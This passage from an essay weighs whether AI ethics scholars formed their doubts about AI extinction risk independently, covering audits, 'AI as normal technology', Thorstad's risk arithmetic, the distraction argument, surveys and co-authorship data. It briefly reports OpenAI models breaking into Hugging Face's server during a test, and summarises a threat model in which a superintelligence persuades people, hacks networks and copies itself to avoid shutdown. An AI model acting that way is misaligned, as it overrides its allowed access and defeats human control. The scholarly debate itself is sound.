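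These skeptics had ties to one another. Dreyfus and Weizenbaum both taught at MIT in the mid-1960s, and Weizenbaum told the historian Daniel Crevier that he was the only member of the AI community seen eating lunch with Dreyfus. Suchman earned her doctorate at Berkeley, where Dreyfus had moved. Crawford and Timnit Gebru co-wrote "Datasheets for Datasets", a 2018 proposal for documenting the data that AI systems learn from, and Bender has often drawn on Weizenbaum.

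Still, they had different reasons. Dreyfus started from the philosophy of Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Weizenbaum from how people responded to ELIZA, Suchman from recordings of people using a photocopier, and Crawford from reports of biased software. Their views seem to have several partly connected sources rather than one. Someone who learned to distrust claims about AI from Suchman's book in 2005 did not get that distrust from Bender. But if 200 scholars learned it from that book, their agreement is not independent, because they all depend on Suchman as others depend on Bender.

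The history also includes several kinds of doubt. Dreyfus and Suchman questioned what the machines of their time could do, Weizenbaum questioned what people should use them for, and Crawford questioned priorities. People already feared intelligent machines, so these scholars could have discussed that fear. Wang quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that as machines improved, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". Early skepticism about AI is therefore good evidence that scholars didn't need Bender or Vinsel to become skeptical, but much weaker evidence that they had separately concluded extinction was unlikely.

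### Working alone and thinking differently

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes deciding for oneself from having a different perspective. People can make up their own minds and still contribute little if they all rely on the same cue. Experts with different skills and knowledge are more likely to notice one another's mistakes.

Wright also rejects an apparent proof, by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, that agreement among more independent experts is always more reliable. Dellsén compares two groups whose members are each equally likely to accept a claim. The members of one group influence each other more, so that group agrees more often. Dellsén then assumes that both groups are equally likely to agree when the claim is true. All of the extra agreement must then happen when the claim is false, which makes the more dependent group's agreement look less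 reliable. But if we assume that the groups are equally likely to agree when the claim is false, the result reverses. An outsider who knows only that one group is more dependent can't tell which assumption is correct.

Influence can even make agreement more reliable. In one of Wright's examples, Jill explains to Iris why a rival hypothesis fails, using facts Iris already knew but had never put together. Iris checks the reasoning before agreeing, so she has still thought for herself, and the two can now rule out more mistakes than either could alone. A field whose members read each other closely may therefore be more reliable than one whose members work in isolation, provided they bring different knowledge and are willing to object.

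The case that these scholars reached their view separately is therefore strongest where they reason from different premises. At least three bodies of work give reasons to doubt extinction risk that don't depend on whether a language model understands what it writes or on who funds AGI research.

### Audits of systems in use

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, the crime prediction program in Crawford's essay. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. Two years later Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. None misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Wang points out that automated systems harmed people in many areas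 of public life long before generative AI was common, and cites Virginia Eubanks's account of a "digital poorhouse".

A researcher who keeps finding that products perform worse than advertised has a sensible reason to doubt the next grand claim. The audits are firsthand evidence, since each could have come out differently, and they are a better basis for an independent opinion than reading an essay about hype.

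As an argument against extinction risk, the evidence from audits assumes that claims about future AI will turn out to be as inflated as past claims about products. The argument would fail if new systems were far more capable than the ones researchers audited. Buolamwini's own work shows how quickly an audit can go out of date. When she and Inioluwa Deborah Raji published a second round of tests in 2019, the three companies from the first audit had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The first audit may well have prompted the improvement, to the auditors' credit, but the failures it found were no guide to what the technology could do a year or two later.

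### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had criticized the pause letter in 2023, made a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they doubt that capability turns quickly into power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment.

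They divide progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and society slowly reorganizes around them. The later stages take decades. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings, retrain workers and manage them differently. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars learn from experience in a similar way, but they took more than two decades to develop, because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so engineers can only expand their tests slowly.

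By one measure, generative AI has spread faster than personal computers did. About 40 percent of American adults had adopted it within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a chatbot costs much less to try than a computer did, and that counting users doesn't show how much each person uses the technology.

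Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to catastrophe. For a capable AI to cause one, it must first acquire a lot of power, and people must then lose control of it. Many people who fear superintelligence expect it to acquire that power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate instead on keeping it from acquiring the power. They think no organization would let an AI system make important decisions until it had done well at less important ones, and a system that took its instructions too literally would fail those early trials.

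A reader who annotated the essay on Hypothesis, a website for commenting on texts, objects that a superintelligent system might persuade people to let it skip the trials. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, or at forecasting elections and other political events. They are not impressed by experiments in which people merely state an opinion or give up a £20 bonus to charity, because those people have so little at stake. If AI proved far more persuasive than people in a test with higher stakes, the reader's objection would be much stronger.

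In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reduced the argument to the claim that a long causal chain separates a new capability from its effects on society, and that risks arise when people deploy a system, not when they develop it. In support, they cite the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 predicted AI's technical progress very accurately but was mostly wrong about its social effects.

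The distinction between development and deployment has looked weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's server during a test. Nobody had released the models or put them in charge of anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving a model any route to a network is a form of deployment, and that OpenAI should have been more careful. That answer would preserve the distinction, but it would make safety depend on how careful AI companies are in their own laboratories.

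The argument depends on institutions deciding, slowly, how much power AI gets. It would fail if AI could take power without permission, or if competing companies and governments gave it power too soon. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Ten months earlier, he and Kapoor had written that the framework would hold even if AI began improving its own capabilities.

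That change matters for independence because an outsider learns more from people whose opinions respond to events. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take AI self-improvement seriously enough to have founded an organization that will, among other things, measure progress towards it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues also treat alignment as one of several defenses society needs. They mainly think other people are wrong about how to prevent extinction, which is some way from dismissing the risk as false.

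Opponents have attacked Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from two directions. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of its claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. Among critics of AI, Watters (2026) objects to the word "normal" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. A scholar who distrusts AI companies won't necessarily accept Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons, which makes it harder to assume that all the skeptics use one method.

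### Thorstad and the arithmetic of risk

The philosopher David Thorstad worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where many of his colleagues were sympathetic to longtermism. He challenges their conclusions with their own methods, so he probably did not pick up his doubts from essays about Silicon Valley.

One of his arguments concerns how much good it does to reduce the risk. Suppose humanity faces the same probability of extinction, r, in every century, and each century that it survives has value v. The expected value of the future is

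v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Now suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later centuries as they are. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, and the expected value of the future becomes v(1 − r + fr)/r. The gain is

v(1 − r + fr)/r − v(1 − r)/r = fv

The risk r has canceled out. If the risk is 20 percent a century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Halving this century's risk adds half a century to that. Eliminating this century's risk altogether would add at most one century, because people who survive it then face the same danger in the next one.

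Longtermists can avoid this result if they believe that we live in a "time of perils", after which the danger will almost disappear, perhaps because people have settled other planets. If humanity then lasted for 10,000 safe centuries, reducing this century's risk from 20 to 10 percent would add 1,000 centuries on average. Thorstad thinks that longtermists have given too little reason to expect such safety, but his objection fails if they are right to expect it. In any case, the objection doesn't make extinction less likely, and the deaths of everyone now alive would be a catastrophe even if humanity had only four centuries left.

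Thorstad separately questions the probability of extinction. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" he argues that AI is unlikely to improve itself at an accelerating rate. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements early, so later ones take more work. A single slow stage, such as running experiments or building chips, can hold up the whole process, and energy and materials are limited. This argument would fail if AI systems found improvements faster than they became harder to find. On his blog he has also reviewed published estimates of existential risks and argued that many are too high for the evidence behind them.

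### Which arguments could fail together

Arguments made by different people from different evidence can still be wrong for the same reason. The table shows how three possible developments would affect the arguments above.

| If this happened | Audits | Narayanan and Kapoor on institutions | Thorstad on self-improvement | Thorstad on the value of reducing risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI began improving itself rapidly | Much weaker | Much weaker | Fails | Unaffected |
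| Organizations gave AI great power before it was reliable | Unaffected | Fails | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| The danger almost disappeared after this century | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Fails |

Rapid self-improvement by AI would do the most damage to these scholars' arguments. It would make past failures a poor guide to future systems. It is also the discontinuity Narayanan warns about, and Thorstad considers it unlikely. It would undermine anyone who relies on *Stochastic Parrots* to argue that such systems can't do anything new.

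Even a partly shared weakness can make arguments much more likely to fail together. If the arguments in the first three columns each had an independent 30 percent chance of failing, all three would fail less than 3 percent of the time. Suppose instead that there is a 20 percent chance that AI improves itself rapidly, which would defeat all three, and that otherwise each has an independent 12.5 percent chance of failing. Each argument still has a 30 percent chance of failing overall, but the chance that all three fail is about 20 percent. An outsider who treated them as independent would be far too confident that at least one was sound.

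Crawford's argument from priorities is less exposed, though a serious chance of extinction within a decade would weaken it too.

The existence of several arguments also doesn't show how many scholars rely on each. If 900 of 1,000 scholars dismissed extinction risk because of *Stochastic Parrots* and a handful had worked through Thorstad's papers, most of the field would be relying on one argument even though several were available.

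### Famous texts and existing opinions

A text can become famous because it says well what many readers already think. Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework turned out to be "widely shared, albeit implicitly". A review in the legal journal Jotwell says "AI as normal technology" could become a catchphrase for disaffected legal scholars and policy experts, as "surveillance capitalism" did. If these scholars were already disaffected, they would get a shared vocabulary from the phrase, but not their opinion. The shared wording would then make later writers' reasons for doubt seem much more alike than they were.

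Lee Vinsel may have reached his view separately. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk he gave to historians in November and published in How to Think About Technology, he describes people's adoption of generative AI as normal and even boring. The title echoes Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, but Vinsel had complained about exaggerated claims for new technology in 2021, four years before it appeared, so he seems to have borrowed their words for an attitude he already had. However, the talk is about how people adopt AI, so it gives little evidence of where his view of extinction came from.

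Readers' recollections of their earlier views are weak evidence, because someone convinced by an essay may come to feel that they always thought so. Gebru recalled her 2015 conversation with Musk in an interview eleven years later. An email or blog post from 2015 would be better evidence of what she thought then.

To find out whether scholars got their view from a text or already held it, a researcher could draw a random sample of those who now dismiss extinction risk and look for what each of them said about it before the text appeared. The sample must be drawn from today's scholars because a search for early skeptics will find some, as the examples of Dreyfus and Crawford show, without showing what the others thought. A good period to search is late 2014 and 2015, just after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, when Stephen Hawking and Musk were warning about AI in the press and people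 in the field had a reason to respond.

If most of the sample had already rejected the risk for the same reasons, the text probably expressed a view they already held. If they had been silent or worried and then adopted both its conclusion and its wording, it probably persuaded them. Some may have reached the conclusion early and taken their reasons from the text later. An outsider could count their conclusions separately but should not treat the borrowed reasons as new evidence. The researcher would also need to check what the scholars had read before making their early statements, since a skeptical blog post from 2017 might repeat Crawford's 2016 essay.

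Many of today's scholars were still in school in 2015 and left no record of what they thought about superintelligence. The best available sign that they judged the matter for themselves is an argument they could not have found in the famous texts.

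## The case that most of them never judged the probability of extinction

The case for discounting the scholars' agreement and the case for its independence both assume that each scholar has judged how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Perhaps most of them haven't. Much of what AI ethics scholars write about extinction risk concerns which problems deserve attention first, who gets to define the danger, and who gains from the definition. Such writing shouldn't be counted as a judgment that extinction is unlikely. It doesn't help anyone estimate the probability, no matter how many papers there are or how independently the scholars wrote them.

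Two replies to a survey of AI experts show the difference. The survey let experts name what they thought was the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* prints some of their answers. One expert wrote that the current approach does not lead to general AI at all, which would make extinction less likely if true. Another wrote that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", which could be correct whether the chance of extinction was one in a billion or one in five.

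### The distraction argument

Critics who object to the priority of extinction risk usually rely on some form of the distraction argument. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Lawmakers, journalists, funders and researchers have limited attention and money.
2. Talk of extinction draws some of that attention and money away from harms that AI is causing now.
3. The present harms have at least as strong a claim on it.
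4. Therefore people should talk less about extinction and more about present harms.

Only the third premise could depend on how likely extinction is, and a critic can defend it without estimating that likelihood. For example, the critic can point out that present harms are certain and that some of them have known remedies.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, defends putting present harms first on grounds of fairness. Belshaw, in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, quotes her as saying that AI systems already threaten or harm low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and many others. She argues that waiting for a threat that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the other threats don't matter until they reach that person. Her argument doesn't depend on extinction being unlikely.

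Other critics object to who is in charge. In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, the former White House science official who signed the FAccT statement, wrote an editorial for Science called *AI safety on whose terms?* They observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the newest models. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical research that dominated AI safety could not answer critical questions. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* summarizes these as what companies should be accountable for and how society should govern a technology that might transform it. Lazar and Nelson wanted an approach that would limit "current and potential dangers of advanced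 AI", so they evidently thought the potential dangers were worth limiting.

Four months later, Vice President Kamala Harris seemed to grant what the critics had asked for. In a speech timed to coincide with Britain's AI Safety Summit, she said that policy must address threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as threats to humanity as a whole. Brian Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, objected in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) that the speech still "firmly anchored policymaking to 'safe AI.'" His objection was to the terms of the debate, so including present harms did not answer it, and a better estimate of the probability of extinction would not either.

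Some scholars say outright that they are not denying the danger. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions why existential risk should be called the most important risk, and argues that wealthy parties in the global North frame it this way at the expense of people elsewhere. But it says existential risks "should not be downplayed entirely".

Two of the best-known critics have plainly judged the probability of extinction. Timnit Gebru's charge of regulatory capture is about power, but in the same October 2026 interview with Democracy Now! she also warned that claims of existential risk were overblown. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that it was "very unlikely and speculative" that AI would destroy humanity, and that the idea took attention away from more important things. The press quotes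 people like them so often that readers can easily assume everyone who makes the distraction argument agrees with them about the odds.

### Three popular arguments and their weak premises

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues, assesses the distraction argument and two others. The group is not neutral, because one member, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. But the paper sets out each argument in numbered premises, so its objections are easy to check.

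The first premise of Swoboda and colleagues' version of the distraction argument is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms.

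They think the evidence for all four effects is weak. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear does. Executives are prominent in policy debates about many industries, and those in tobacco and energy typically played down the risks. Companies also respond to present harms that hurt their brands. In February 2024 Google took its Gemini image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

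Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the second premise, because attention isn't always a fixed quantity. They rely on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that as worry about extinction rose, interest in AI ethics grew or held steady, judging by Google searches and the funding of AI ethics organizations. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, money spent cleaning a model's training data to reduce bias might do nothing to prevent extinction.

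The California example is good evidence against the claim that legislators had lost interest in the present. The evidence about trends is weaker. If interest in AI ethics grew by 10 percent, it might have grown by 30 percent without the talk of extinction. In that case the talk would have distracted people even though interest rose. Swoboda and colleagues show that critics have not proved the distraction, but they do not rule it out.

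According to the argument from human frailty, AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, malice or poor regulation. We already have other reasons to reduce those failings, and doing so would also reduce the danger from AI, so there is supposedly little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues object mainly to this last inference, because someone has to study how a catastrophe would happen to know which failings could lead to it. They also doubt that every such catastrophe requires a human failing. A defender could reply that any technological disaster involves one if we trace the decisions back far enough, but then the first premise is trivially true and doesn't help anyone decide what to work on.

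The third argument is that a superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints before it could kill everyone, and people could stop it at each. They could decline to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, refuse to automate the whole economy, deny it access to weapons, or switch it off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that humans would notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was saying that AI did pose an existential risk, mostly through deliberate misuse.

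Swoboda and colleagues doubt any checkpoint that comes after a superintelligence exists, because it could make money, persuade people, break into networks and copy itself elsewhere before anyone tried to switch it off. They infer much of this from the definition of superintelligence as an intellect far better than ours at almost everything. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish capability from power, would not accept the inference so quickly. Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before anyone builds such a machine more promising, but it requires people to recognize a dangerous system in advance and then cooperate. They point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause in 2023.

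Of the three arguments, only the one about checkpoints bears directly on whether extinction will happen. If people can stop a dangerous machine at five separate points, extinction is less likely. The conclusions of the other two are about where attention and money should go. This only weakly supports the view that much dismissal isn't about probability, because Swoboda and colleagues chose the arguments they thought most popular and deliberately did not ask which critics accept which premises.

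### What frightening headlines do to other worries

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), tested the psychological part of the claim that talk of extinction distracts people. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 from the United States.

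Each participant saw either no headlines or five, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines were about existential threats, another's about immediate harms and a third's about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

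The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, some differences will look significant by chance, so "significant" here means significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
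| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people slightly more worried about existential harm. They did not reliably reduce worry about immediate harm, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point drop in worry about immediate harm in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance. The drop did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one from each category. In all groups, people thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so.

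These are good experiments, but they test only the effect of five headlines on ratings that participants gave in the same survey. Years of coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also give every danger a nine, whereas a minister with £100 million has to choose what to fund. If Britain would otherwise have spent its taskforce money on auditing welfare algorithms, then fear of extinction did take money from work on a present harm, and no survey of the public would have detected it. If the money would otherwise have gone to roads, AI ethics lost no funding.

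*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that covers the experiments, similarly counts them as evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas. Hoes was also careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further. It cites the experiments and concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

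Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that the public worries more about AI when campaigners mention jobs, relationships and mental health than when they mention extinction. If so, anyone who wants voters to care about extinction may do best to start with present harms that voters already recognize. Concern about present harms and concern about extinction, which supposedly compete for attention, would then reinforce each other.

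The journalist Kelsey Piper has a different reply to the distraction argument, which is that the harms critics call neglected have changed from bias to autonomous weapons. This raises the suspicion that the critics' conclusion stays the same whatever the harm. Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept in September 2026, is some evidence for the change. It says that readers offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centers and AI war machines. But critics have not stopped raising bias. A month earlier, in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Gebru was still talking about how AI entrenches bias and inequality. The concern about weapons is not new either, since a Nature editorial that made the distraction argument in June 2023 already warned about military AI.

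Piper's observation is a weak objection by itself, because a list of present harms should change as the present does. It matters more because the new harms have something in common with extinction fears. A scholar who worries about machines that choose whom to kill is closer to people who fear extinction than a scholar who audits hiring software is, and may find it harder to say that AI ethics scholars are competing with those people for attention.

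Even if the distraction argument is completely wrong, an outsider learns nothing from that about how likely extinction is, because the argument is about press coverage and funding.

### The 3 percent who worry most about extinction

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk. People often cite this result as evidence that the field considers extinction unlikely.

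The team works in science and technology studies (STS) at University College London. It collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers on a large preprint site between January 2020 and February 2024, in four categories covering AI, machine learning, computer vision and language. It emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. About 7,600 began the survey in the summer of 2024, and 4,260 gave usable answers. The question about worries was open-ended, and 3,718 people answered it. The researchers sorted the replies by hand into 51 categories, assigning each reply to up to three.

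Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Existential risk got 3.4 percent. Some related worries were counted separately: "alignment and control" (4 percent), "advanced AI" (2), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and "disempowerment" (1). These five categories total 12 percent, and some replies may have been counted in more than one, so few researchers worried most about risks of this kind. Some replies about malicious use may have concerned catastrophes, but the percentages don't show how many.

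The low figure doesn't show that researchers think extinction is improbable, because the question made each person choose a single greatest worry. Only 4.5 percent chose bias, and the other 95.5 percent know that biased AI exists but worry more about something else. A researcher who puts extinction at 10 percent may worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Another who puts it at one in 10,000 may still worry about it most, because everyone would die. People choose for many reasons, including how bad the harm would be, how soon it would come and whether it affects their own work.

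Researchers' beliefs about AI's future do affect their answers somewhat. Among those who thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Their answer to another question is probably a better guide to how likely they think extinction is. When the team asked about AI's overall balance, 87 percent said that the benefits outweighed or matched the risks. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone would find that hard to say, but someone who put the chance at 2 percent might not.

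O'Donovan and colleagues infer more from the 3 percent than the question supports. They take it to indicate that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. Yet 51 percent of their respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, and only 24 percent disagreed. The team didn't define AGI, so some respondents may have had something modest in mind, but the answers don't suggest that researchers generally find the idea absurd.

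They chose an open question because they object to asking survey respondents for probabilities. They criticize a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In their view, such surveys treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hide how uncertain and divided they are, and give them no chance to say that the danger lies elsewhere. They add that an organization focused on existential risk ran the 2023 survey.

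Much of this is fair. Expertise in computer vision does not make anyone good at forecasting human extinction, and people who have never thought about the question will still enter a number in a survey. Hoes and Gilardi mention an earlier survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome such as extinction. That number may be a poor measure of the danger. But if researchers can't give meaningful probabilities, the outsider can't infer a low probability from what they worry about. The 5 percent also doesn't conflict with the 3 percent. The 3 percent is a share of people and the 5 percent is a typical person's estimate, so both could describe the same group.

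Neither survey was designed to represent AI ethics scholars. O'Donovan and colleagues included some social scientists who study AI, but they did not draw on the preprint site's category for computers and society, where much of the ethics literature appears. They also asked their question more than two years ago, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

### From a priority to a probability

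The philosopher Huw Price (2024) offers a way to infer probabilities from priorities. In *Big bang, low bar*, he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a Space Shuttle. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the actual risk at about 1 in 100, and seven people died when Challenger exploded in 1986. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, and Price suggests that an acceptable risk of it would be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts very roughly at 1 in 10 million.

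If Price is right, a scholar who says that society can ignore extinction risk is committed to thinking it extremely improbable. But few AI ethics scholars say that. Someone who spends a career on biased welfare software has chosen what to work on, and can still be glad that other people work on extinction risk.

Someone can also be committed to a belief without having formed it. A driver who never wears a seat belt is committed to thinking that a crash is unlikely, but nobody would use the driver's habits to estimate how often cars crash. Price says the most charitable explanation for the Nature editorial, which called stories about existential risk "fearmongering", is that its editors missed the principle altogether. If so, they had not carefully judged the risk to be below some threshold, and their dismissal is not evidence that the risk is that low.

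Even when scholars compare the two problems carefully, an outsider may learn little about the probability of extinction from their choice. Suppose a funder can either save 10,000 lives by fixing hospital software or pay for research that would reduce the probability of extinction, p, by one part in 10,000. The research would save 8 billion × p/10,000 lives on average, or 800,000p. A funder who wants to save the most lives and chooses the hospitals must think that p is below 10,000/800,000, or 1.25 percent. But if the research would reduce p by only one part in a million, it would save at most 8,000 lives on average, even if extinction were otherwise certain. The funder should choose the hospitals whatever p is, so an outsider would learn nothing about p from the choice.

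That inference holds only if the funder also believes that the research would work well enough to compete, that money spent on one project is lost to the other, and that adding up lives is the right way to decide. Many AI ethics scholars would reject the last of these. Torres does, and Whittaker's argument is about whose suffering counts, which adding up lives can't settle. Many of the harms these scholars study, such as wrongful arrests, don't involve deaths.

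A statement about priorities is still slight evidence of what a scholar believes about extinction. Suppose scholars who think the risk negligible would put present harms first 95 percent of the time, and scholars who take it seriously would do so 70 percent of the time, since they too chose to work on present harms. An outsider who was 50 percent confident that a scholar thought the risk negligible should become about 58 percent confident after reading such a statement. The outsider would still need to know how well the scholar could judge the risk.

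A better test would be to ask scholars whether they would change their priorities if they became convinced that AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years. Any who would are relying on a lower probability now, and the outsider can ask where they got it. The others have a view about justice or power that doesn't depend on the probability, so the outsider should not count them as evidence for or against a high probability of extinction.

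Nobody knows how many scholars would fall into each group. Lazar, Nelson, Chen and Whittaker are only four people, and an outsider could list four others who call the danger imaginary, so "most" is a guess. But the distinction could change the count a lot. If 1,000 scholars object to the attention that extinction risk gets, and 700 of them object only on grounds of priority or power, then only 300 have given an opinion about the probability. The other 700 have not said that the danger is real, either. For estimating how likely extinction is, the only relevant question about independence is whether those 300 reached their opinion separately.

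## What the evidence shows about how much these scholars share

Nobody has directly measured how independently AI ethics scholars formed their views of extinction risk. Researchers have measured which scholars write papers together and which topics the papers cover, and anyone can check which sources a critic cites.

### Who writes with whom

For *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT, AIES and the main conferences on machine learning and language processing. To find the papers on ethics or safety, they searched for 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", and 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking". In a trial, the ethics keywords also matched 56 percent of the papers that were not about ethics, so they used a language model to check the titles and abstracts of the matching papers and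 remove those mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

They labeled each author by checking the keywords in that author's papers against an ethics list and a safety list. Authors who matched only one list counted as pure ethics or pure safety, and those who matched both counted as mixed. They then took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together.

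In this network, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same community. Among collaborations involving safety researchers, the share was 73.5 percent, and among those involving ethics researchers it was 68.2 percent. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the two communities counts only once in the overall figure but is included in both communities' figures. Out of 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each. Ethics researchers took part in 53 of these, and 36 of the 53, or about 68 percent, were with one another. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of all collaborations would have been between the two communities.

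These percentages fit together exactly if every author belongs to one community or the other, but 51 percent of the authors were mixed. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each to a side. Either choice could make the divide look sharper than it is. The mixed label is also crude, because "testing" and "validation" are on the safety list. A fairness scholar who mentions testing a hiring program could count as mixed without any interest in AI safety.

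Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract, including the version they published in July 2026, that 5 percent of papers are responsible for more than 85 percent of the connections between the communities, but their results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors, about 230 people, lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the same share of authors still lay on 86.4 percent of the paths. The figure is therefore weak evidence of a divide, because a few prolific people connect much of this network however its members are labeled.

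The distances between researchers in the co-authorship network are a less prominent result, but they matter more for independence. A co-author is one step away, and a co-author's co-author is two. Only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers were within five steps of each other, compared with 16.9 percent of pairs of one ethics and one safety researcher, and 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers. Within three steps, the figure was slightly higher for pairs of ethics researchers (2.3 percent) than for mixed pairs (1.8 percent). Ethics researchers seem to work in small clusters with few links between them. One would expect more links if a handful of mentors had trained most of the field and published with their students.

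However, a scholar can be persuaded by Timnit Gebru without writing a paper with her. Roytburg and Miller chose not to study citations, which they consider a noisier sign of influence, and they left out journals, preprints and blog posts. They measured working relationships, but two people who wrote a paper together on facial recognition may never have discussed extinction.

### What the two fields write about

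To compare the subject matter of the two fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed the risks and remedies studied in each. One of them then read the titles and abstracts of all 3,550 papers in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories.

Researchers in both fields studied transparency, reproducibility, weak governance, the sources of training data and, increasingly, malicious use. They often studied the same subject for different reasons. Ethics researchers tended to want explanations of a system's outputs so that people could hold someone accountable after it failed, while safety researchers wanted them in order to prevent the failure.

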